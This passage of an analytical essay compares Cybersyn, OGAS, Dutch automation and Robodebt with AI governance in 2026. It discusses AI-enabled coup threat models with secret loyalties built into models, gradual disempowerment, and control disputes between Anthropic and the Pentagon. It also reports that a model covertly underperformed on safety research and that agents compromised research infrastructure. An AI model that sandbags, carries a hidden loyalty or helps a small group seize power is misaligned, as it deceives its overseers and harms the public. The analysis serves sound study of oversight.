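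The argument covers only large offices that process thousands of similar cases, and leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. It works best where the law has an "if this, then that" form that a programmer can copy, and less well where an official has to weigh competing interests. In a later chapter, Zouridis et al. describe the original result as tentative. The form of the law may matter less for AI that learns from past decisions, because nobody has to write the rule down first. It would then be harder to find the person who made the choice.

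Cybersyn's monitoring of factories resembles the Dutch pattern, since the engineers who modelled a plant decided in advance what would count as a fault. But the Dutch computers issued the grant or the fine themselves, while a warning from Cyberstride had no effect unless somebody acted on it. Few people did, so the engineers' discretion mattered little in practice. The 1964 design for OGAS would have given the staff of the new state committee similar discretion, but over the whole Soviet economy rather than a hundred Chilean firms.

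### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an automated rule is wrong. The scheme began in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the taxed income evenly across the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's real earnings.

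The law, however, based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she then spends on benefits. Her yearly income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system therefore calculates $1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight on benefits, or $13,000 in all, and issues a demand for repayment.

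Before Robodebt, the department treated discrepancies between tax records and declared incomes only as a reason to look more closely. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extract from the official inquiry, describes how compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little work by officers as possible. People now had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

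In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people responded, which should have warned officials how often the system would fall back on averages. By 27 January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

Plenty of people objected. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A note to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. But the proposal sent to Cabinet the following month left out averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister explaining why averages gave wrong results. The government kept the scheme and attacked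 its critics in the media.

Front-line staff were no more successful. Colleen Taylor was one of several public servants who told the inquiry that nobody had taken their concerns seriously, according to The Canberra Times. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in February 2017 she emailed the head of her department, who she feared was being misled about the scheme. Under the old procedure, an officer who doubted a debt could have telephoned the employer before raising it, but now Taylor could only ask her superiors to change the system.

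The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, might have been able to stop it. But he relied on the departments for information, and in April 2017 he found that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

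Like a Soviet ministry, Cabinet and the Ombudsman therefore had formal authority over a body that also supplied their information. But while Soviet factories misled the officials who ran the computers, Australian officials misled the people meant to oversee them. Many welfare recipients had supplied correct figures that the system set aside.

The government stopped raising debts from averages alone and promised to repay the money only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The department's own lawyers had raised the problem nearly five years earlier. Wong (2024), in *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*, reports that the Australian Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

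Robodebt fits the Dutch pattern only in part. Front-line officers lost their discretion, but senior officials promoted the averaging rule and ministers wanted the savings, so the rule was not just a programmer's own interpretation of the law. Robodebt is also an extreme case. It is known in such detail because it failed badly enough to prompt a royal commission, which rarely happens to automated systems that pay people correctly.

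The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback. It also wanted departments to make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit them. Publishing the rules would make errors easier to find, but the welfare council had already found this error from outside. An auditor would have helped more if it could examine the system without relying on the department's account, and if someone had to act on its findings.

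A later Australian case shows that changing the law may not be enough to change how an automated system works. The Targeted Compliance Framework can stop payments to job seekers who do not complete required tasks. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined why the responsible department had not updated its policies and computer systems to reflect a change in the law that it had itself developed. The department took a significant amount of time to notice the omission. A separate review for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations traced most of the framework's problems to its original design and introduction in 2018, so choices officials made then still affected people's payments after parliament had changed the rules.

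## Could officials and workers still block or redirect a system run by AI?

As of late 2026, officials and workers can usually still block or redirect a system run by AI, because AI depends on people to set its tasks, correct its mistakes and do most physical work. But that dependence is shrinking. Factory managers could withhold figures from Cybersyn, and Soviet ministries could delay OGAS, because no machine could do their jobs. If AI can do such jobs, a government or company may no longer need the consent of the people who do them now.

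### How AI could remove a check on rulers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) give the most direct version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Even a dictator has needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups could refuse. AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper, therefore starts with how people stage coups without AI. The paper argues that once AI can do this work better than people, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. It could happen in several ways:

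- A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The leader of an AI project builds a secret loyalty into systems that other organisations install. Military robots, for example, might pass their security tests and later take part in a coup.
- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they are strong enough to take over.

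Chile and the Soviet Union provide evidence about this argument's starting claim that rulers need other people's cooperation, but not about secret loyalties or machines that fight, since Cybersyn and the Soviet systems only calculated and reported. CORFO's daily reports are a weak parallel to exclusive access. They gave ministers information about the factories that nobody else had, but the ministers still needed drivers to move the trucks.

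An invented example shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing and warning others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If AI cuts the number of officials to five, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A hundred copies of one AI model would not make up for the missing officials, because the copies would probably all respond the same way. Good training by the model's developers might make every copy refuse illegal orders, which would be a stronger check than the officials were. But perhaps no copy would refuse if someone had secretly changed that training.

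Real officials do not decide independently, since fear can make a whole office comply. One person's resistance may also achieve nothing, as Colleen Taylor found when she warned the head of her department about Robodebt. Allende was overthrown even though the coup needed soldiers' cooperation. General Prats, who was loyal to the constitution, had resigned as head of the army less than three weeks earlier, and enough soldiers obeyed the commanders who replaced him. A coup is harder to organise when it depends on people, and AI would remove that check, although the check has often failed.

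Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI developers enforce rules against this kind of misuse, test their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the strongest ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A leader who needed three suppliers' systems for a coup would then have to corrupt all three. These measures would make other organisations a check on the leader, partly replacing the one that soldiers and officials provide when they can refuse to cooperate.

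### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to seize power or that AI is hostile. Its argument has five steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because people vote, buy and choose, and partly because all three depend on people's work.
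2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work, and competition pushes companies and governments to adopt it.
3. As these systems come to need people less, they respond less to what people want.
4. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that need few workers might use their wealth to influence the law, and a state that taxes those companies might have less reason to listen to its citizens.
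5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the change.

The histories bear on the first two steps and on part of the third. Soviet industry depended completely on its workers. This gave them room for small evasions, such as the bearing workshop's summer holidays, but very little say over the plan and seldom any influence over policy. That weakens the first step, at least for dictatorships, because it suggests that a state can need people's work without serving their interests. Chile fits the argument better, because its factory committees took over hiring and scheduling partly as a result of the government's need for workers to keep production going.

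As for the second step, Soviet computers seem to have replaced fewer clerks than their designers expected. But Soviet ministries faced little competition, so they could use computers badly without serious consequences. A private company whose rivals had cut their costs might have less freedom to do so.

The Dutch grants office comes closest to the third step. Its officials lost their discretion, but students got more consistent decisions and parliament kept control of the law. Losing influence as an official is therefore different from losing it as a citizen. The last two steps concern a whole society, and neither Cybersyn nor OGAS lasted long enough or covered enough of society to test them.

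*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this argument and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Events twice overtook the plans for OGAS, which is good reason to doubt that assumption. But a pause in AI progress would not by itself give people back the jobs or decisions they had already lost.

### Why institutions might slow AI down

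In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to hold AI back for much longer. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and slowly changing how organisations work to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems, so more capable AI need not mean less human control.

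They extended the argument in two later pieces. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they wrote that no capability threshold would lead to sudden effects, because organisations would still have to adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) explained that "normal" did not mean AI's effects would be small or predictable.

OGAS fits their theory only in part. The ministries delayed the design and redirected it to suit themselves, but weak machines also caused some of the delay, and an organisation adopting AI today has far better equipment.

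Slow change can also lead to the same result as fast change. Officials at the Dutch grants office had about two decades to object to automation, but each step probably looked too small to be worth a fight. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably argue that slow change gives parliaments and courts time to correct mistakes, but this helps only if someone uses that time.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. The objection is sound as far as it goes. AI might help with the reorganisation that now slows its spread, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. But it is hard to say how much AI would help where the obstacle is a minister who opposes the reorganisation.

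Emergencies are another exception. During the October 1972 strike, the Chilean government extended its telex network within weeks, when the people who might have argued about their powers had a more urgent problem. A leader who wanted to install AI quickly would meet the least resistance during an emergency.

### How much work still needs people

By late 2026 many American workers had tried AI but few relied on it. Gallup's survey page *Artificial Intelligence* shows that in August 16 per cent of employees used it at work every day, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 53 per cent at least a few times a year. About half said their organisation had adopted AI tools, but only 26 per cent said it had communicated a clear plan for using them. In May, 65 per cent of employees at organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but just 14 per cent strongly agreed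 that it had transformed how work got done.

Other surveys had similar results. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup report, found that frequent AI users spent less time searching and writing, but most of them noticed no change in how much they collaborated or how much mental effort they made. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer and found that 55 per cent of workers did not use AI regularly.

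These results support Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change across the economy. But a coup would require AI only in a few important places, such as an army, a security service or an AI company, so averages are little help in judging that risk. Use is already very uneven. Daily use reached 44 per cent in technology, compared with 8 to 17 per cent in most industries. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9 per cent of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

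AI companies are much further along. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its research staff worked that August. For every day of human work, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, did 3.1 days' worth, measured by running time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to expand, pause or release a system.

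Google DeepMind also depended on its staff. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

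The following month, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile fully with the October finding, even if some of those gains came after the report. The October finding is probably the better guide to that date because it came from a formal assessment. But both describe AI that works with scientists, so neither suggests that the company could do without them.

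Workers' power to resist depends on how many of them the company needs. Even if someone has to steer 88 per cent of code changes, the company can manage with fewer engineers if each can steer ten times as many changes as before. OpenAI also reports that fewer researchers attended the sessions where other teams helped them fix their experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. That saves time, but colleagues who help with an experiment also learn what it is for. If a researcher were doing something improper, an agent might fix the experiment without anyone else finding out.

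OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. If it succeeds, the 2026 figures will soon be a poor guide to how much power its staff have.

### What has changed since Cybersyn and OGAS

Whether people can successfully resist a system depends on what the system requires from them. The table compares the earlier projects with AI on five such conditions.

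| Condition | Cybersyn and OGAS | AI in late 2026 | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on reported data | Factories supplied nearly all the figures | Many records are by-products of digital work | Unclear |
| Staff needed to carry out orders | People had to act on every result | Software can complete some office tasks itself | Harder in offices, little changed elsewhere |
| Reading unstructured records | Computers needed coded numbers | AI can read letters, reports and messages | Harder |
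| Speed of installation | Years of building and wiring | Often an update to existing computers | Harder where AI is already in use |
| Private ownership | The state owned the machines | Companies own many of the leading systems | Unclear |

A Chilean manager could withhold data from Cybersyn by not sending a telex. That would be much harder today, because payments, deliveries, door passes and machine sensors leave records without his help. But these records may still omit the most important information. A sensor can measure how much cloth a loom produces, but not how much it could produce with better yarn. AI also makes it easy to write a convincing false report. A Soviet factory needed skilled clerks to keep its false figures consistent with each other, and a language model could do much of that work. Inspectors would have AI too, so it is unclear who would gain.

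Cyberstride could only issue warnings, but an AI system with access to a welfare agency's computers could stop a payment, write to the recipient and answer the complaint. The officer who might have doubted the decision would never see it, as already happened to some extent with Robodebt. Physical work still requires people, who can refuse to drive the truck, repair the loom or make the arrest much as they could in 1972. Capable robots would change this, and the argument about coups depends heavily on them.

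The greatest change from Cybersyn and OGAS is probably that AI can read ordinary language. A planner using AI could search thousands of road inspections for bridges too weak to carry a cement truck. That would have helped Gosplan, but only if someone had written the weakness down. An older specialist would still have some bargaining power because of what he knew and had never recorded.

The same ability could help a ruler find people likely to refuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government has AI read the messages of 10,000 officials, 50 of whom would disobey an illegal order. The AI correctly identifies 90 per cent of the 50 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

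- correctly flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- wrongly flagged: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199

Fewer than one in five of the 244 flagged officials would have disobeyed. A court would find this far too inaccurate, but a ruler willing to be unjust could dismiss all 244 and thereby remove nine tenths of the people who might have stopped him. Officials who knew about the searches would also be more careful about sharing their doubts with each other, making it harder to refuse together.

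The Soviet ministries resisted OGAS most effectively by delaying it, but delay may not work as well against AI. An organisation that already runs its work on connected computers can add AI without constructing a building, and a supplier can change the model for all its customers overnight. Officials would then have little time to study a change before it affected their work. Where AI is not yet in use, officials can still delay decisions about which records it may see and what it may do without approval, and Gallup's figures suggest that most employers have not even explained their plans to their staff.

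Private ownership could make an AI system easier or harder to block or redirect. A company can refuse a government's request in a way the TsSU never could, because the company's managers do not owe their jobs to a minister. But officials who use a company's system may have no access to its model and no say when the company changes it. Soviet ministries avoided this dependence by insisting on their own computers.

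### Whom resistance protects

Refusals to cooperate in the Chilean and Soviet cases were often not responses to illegal orders, which makes them harder to admire. The truck owners who stopped work in October 1972, for example, were withholding their cooperation from an elected government. The telex network helped that government because it let ministers depend on the truck owners a little less. Technology that reduces a government's dependence on particular groups can therefore protect a democracy from a determined minority, but it can also protect a dictator from the rest of the population.

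Soviet resistance was similarly mixed. Ministries refused to share control, which limited what any single office in Moscow could know and command. Their refusal also protected their own power and false reporting at the levels below them. A manager who asked for more steel than he needed protected his workers' bonuses, possibly at the expense of bonuses at another factory.

Preserving every opportunity for obstruction as a safeguard against AI would therefore be a mistake. The Dutch official who refused a grant because a student had arrived by car was also using discretion. A better safeguard would let people refuse openly, give their reasons and have someone outside the chain of command judge those reasons. A prosecutor can openly defend cancelling a fine because a road sign was missing, but a manager who falsifies a stock report depends on concealment.

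Superiors can ignore or punish open refusal. A Soviet director who openly rejected his target would have risked his job, while one who quietly understated what his enterprise could produce usually kept it. Hidden resistance may be all people have when there is no honest way to object. If AI makes it much harder to hide anything, people will need protected ways to object even more, and a government that installs the AI without providing them gains power even if it never gives an illegal order.

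### Refusal inside AI companies

The people who build a dangerous AI system are best placed to stop it early. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

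On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for leaving while these companies depend on a limited number of skilled people, because enough departures could slow them down, and people who leave can speak more freely. But each departure removes a person who might have noticed a problem or refused to approve a release. A few resignations spread over several months are also easy to absorb, especially for a company whose AI agents are doing more of the work.

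I think the advice to leave makes most sense for people who have already objected and got nowhere. A safety researcher who can still delay a release would lose that ability by leaving. A threat to leave also becomes less effective each year if the company needs fewer staff. Chile's truck owners could do so much damage because the government had so few other trucks it could use.

Other employees have tried acting together without leaving. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI development, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Going to the government makes sense because a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. But the signers are still working, so the statement puts much less pressure on their employers than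 a strike would.

Replacing staff with AI would not necessarily remove all reluctance from the work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. But hidden underperformance is no substitute for accountable human refusal, because nobody could know there was anything to challenge, let alone hear the model's reasons and dispute them.

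Managers can still stop a system when they choose to. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on Astra again because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

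In the week after the August restrictions, the computing capacity assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. The other models must therefore have started with nearly three times as much capacity as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction achieved its purpose of moving Astra to more secure conditions. But employees who wanted the company to do less AI research overall would have needed to control its computers as well as one model.

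## Who controls the AI systems that governments and firms now depend on?

The companies that train the leading AI models hold more of the six points of control than anyone else, but how many they hold depends on where a model runs. A developer can monitor and interrupt a model that customers use through its own service, but may lose both powers when it gives a customer a copy. Anthropic and the US government fought over this difference for much of 2026, and their court papers give an unusually detailed account of who controls what.

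### One model under two arrangements

Anthropic sells its Claude models commercially and supplies separate versions, called Claude Gov, to national security agencies. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes both. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor cannot change what the model does. Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude Gov model, it cannot alter it or shut it down. To make changes, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Department of Defense would test before approving it for use.

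| Point of control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on defence systems |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goals | The customer, within Anthropic's usage policy | The department, within limits in a contract |
| Building the model | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Supplying the data | The customer | The department and its contractors |
| Seeing the results | The customer, with some automatic monitoring | The department and its contractors |
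| Acting on them or overriding them | The customer, though safeguards may interrupt | The department |
| Paying and owning | The customer pays, Anthropic owns the model | The department pays, Anthropic owns the model, and cloud companies and contractors provide the platforms |

The cloud companies have more power than the last row suggests. They help test each new model, and Anthropic reaches the department only through them and other contractors. A cloud company that stopped hosting Claude could cut off both the developer and its customers.

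Employees who use these systems usually have much less control over them than the employer that buys them. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the commercial version, and it refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. An employee at a small firm would probably have had to work around the refusals.

When an AI system helps decide something about a person, that person often controls none of the six points, though records of their life may supply the data. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans, which protected people who had probably never heard of the contract. But those people were not parties to it, and Anthropic could not see what the department was doing, so only the department would have known if it was breaking the rule.

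A regulator might have filled that gap, but the government's checks examined whether it could trust its supplier, not how it would treat other people when using the product. The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified work.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

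OpenAI sets its models' goals in a public document called the Model Spec. A new version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of priority in which OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers (the firms that build products on its models) direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

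Suppose a property company uses an OpenAI model to answer its tenants and tells it to discuss only repairs. A tenant, who had no part in writing OpenAI's rules or the company's, asks whether his rent increase is legal. The question doesn't break OpenAI's rules, but the company's instruction takes priority over his request, so he probably won't get an answer.

Publishing the rules gives outsiders something to check a system's behavior against. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said an earlier version of the spec was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request, so a user could at least point to a refusal that had no basis in the spec. Chilean workers had nothing like this, because the engineers who set the limits for what counted as a fault at their factory did not show them those limits.

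The document is less helpful where its rules conflict or do not cover a case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and do not teach readers what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If he is right, the staff who train the models decide many of those cases, much as the designers of the Dutch grants system decided what the law on travel expenses meant.

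OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that neither the benefits of AI nor control over it should be concentrated in a few hands. Yet one company writes the rules for everyone who uses its models. Its control over those models is also incomplete. OpenAI's own researchers found that GPT-6 Astra was covertly doing worse work on some safety research. The company can write a goal into the Model Spec without being sure that training has produced it.

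### Anthropic's trustees and founders

The people who can replace a company's leaders have some control over its models. At most companies, these are the shareholders. Anthropic gave part of this power to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company's outside lawyers describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Their power over the board would grow until they chose a majority of its members. The trust also picks its own members. Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

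Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the trust elects most of the board, while a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders could give away 80 per cent of their stock, as they have promised, and keep that vote. It lapses only once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

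On paper, the trustees could appoint directors who would dismiss the chief executive. Their real authority is harder to judge. They presumably learn most of what they know about the models from the people they are supposed to supervise, as a Soviet ministry did from its factories. The terms of the trust can also be amended, so the trustees' authority depends heavily on who would have to agree to a change.

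The written rules alone would not show who is in control, since few Chilean factories followed their own rules when they filled their councils. A public disagreement between Anthropic's trustees and its founders would be far more informative than the filing, but there does not seem to have been one. The arrangement divides power between founders and trustees and reserves no seats for customers, employees or the people affected by Claude's answers.

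### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

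On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep out suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

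Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic presented evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The penalty could therefore have cost it far more than the contract was worth.

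Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department was relying on two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She found no sign that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

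The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing national security work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November the court had still not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

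In practice, the department got what it wanted before either ruling. Michael said in June that about two thirds of the move away from Anthropic was complete, according to MeriTalk. Judge Lin's decision did not require the department to keep using Claude. Michael said after her ruling that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

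### Whether a contract term is a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute made a more careful version of the argument in a brief filed in Washington supporting the government. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because people accountable to voters should set the terms of war.

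The point about accountability is a good one, since nobody elected Amodei and a different company might have chosen much worse limits. But a supplier has a veto only if it can stop an operation, and Anthropic had no means of doing so. It could have sued for breach of contract if it had somehow found out about a breach. The department could also have bought from another supplier from the start, as Judge Lin said it was free to do.

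Michael did have evidence for his claim that Anthropic wanted a part in operational decisions. He said that in December 2025 its leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the department called them in real time. An officer waiting on the phone for a company's permission would reasonably call that a veto, even if he could technically go ahead without it. The offer was poor, and the company would have done better to write the exceptions into the contract.

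The judges in Washington worried instead about what Anthropic might build into its next model. Independent testing reduces that risk but may miss behaviour that the test prompts don't trigger. In California, however, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings its users cannot inspect, which is a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly. The department could answer that only Anthropic had announced objections to some of its work and so had a motive to interfere. But a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to argue about its objections by email for three months first, as Anthropic did.

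### A request about cryptography

The government later made a request about AI research, which it also did not control. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the codes that protect bank payments and private messages. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies had told the government that their AI had found weaknesses.

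In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

| | The NSA's reported request | The companies' statement |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Pause it | No pause announced |
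| Who may work on it | A small team coordinating with the agency | Access to the findings restricted |
| Use of the models by others | Not part of the reported request | New safeguards against developing attacks |

Both the request and the statement would keep the findings among few people. The main difference is that the request would have given the NSA a large part in choosing who did the research, while the statement left that decision to the companies. The comparison is uneven, though, because the request is known only through a newspaper, whereas the statement is in the companies' own words.

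In Chile, factories sent figures to the state, and factory managers may have been the last to learn what the computer had found. In this case, two private companies saw the results first, and the state depended on them to find out. An agency that both protects and breaks codes may want a weakness repaired or may want to use it before anyone else does. Pausing the research at two companies would do little to stop a third. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

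### Who has captured what

There seems to be no clear case of an AI supplier capturing a government's systems, as the TsSU tried to capture the Soviet network. Anthropic could neither see nor change what ran on the department's machines. The department did depend on the company, since Hegseth declared it a risk but ordered it to keep providing its services for up to six months. Dependence gives a supplier only an opportunity for capture, though, and there is no evidence that Anthropic used it for anything beyond trying to keep two contract terms.

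On 27 February, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, told agencies that its USAi platform would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. Within about a week, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had also cut off access. One department's dispute had determined which tools the others could use. This was the closest case to one agency capturing a shared system, but it was more an exercise of central command, because the president gave the order and the General Services Administration gained nothing obvious from it.

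A government came closest to taking control of a supplier when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its commercial product on the military's terms. He excluded Anthropic instead, so the company lost the military as a customer but kept its limits on how the product could be used.

The pressure on other suppliers may matter more in the long run. In January Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services must allow any lawful use, and he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety provisions as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place. This does not prove that OpenAI gave up a limit it would otherwise have kept,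 but any supplier could see that the department had broken with Anthropic for keeping one.

### The lessons historians draw

Medina drew lessons for today from Cybersyn in two 2015 essays. *The Cybersyn Revolution* argues that a government can push for technology that benefits ordinary people, but can also do the opposite. It also argues that designers build their assumptions about class and gender into their machines, and that technology alone will not create a better society. Older equipment can be enough if people use it inventively, as Chile did with its telex network. *Rethinking Algorithmic Regulation* compares Cybersyn with more recent proposals for governments to measure results continuously and let software adjust the rules.

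The warning about governments looks well founded after the events of 2026, when a company wanted a limit on surveillance and a government department wanted it removed. The more hopeful half of the lesson is weaker. Allende's government did push for a system that would include workers, but its engineers mostly dealt with managers. A government's good intentions achieve little unless somebody checks what its engineers do.

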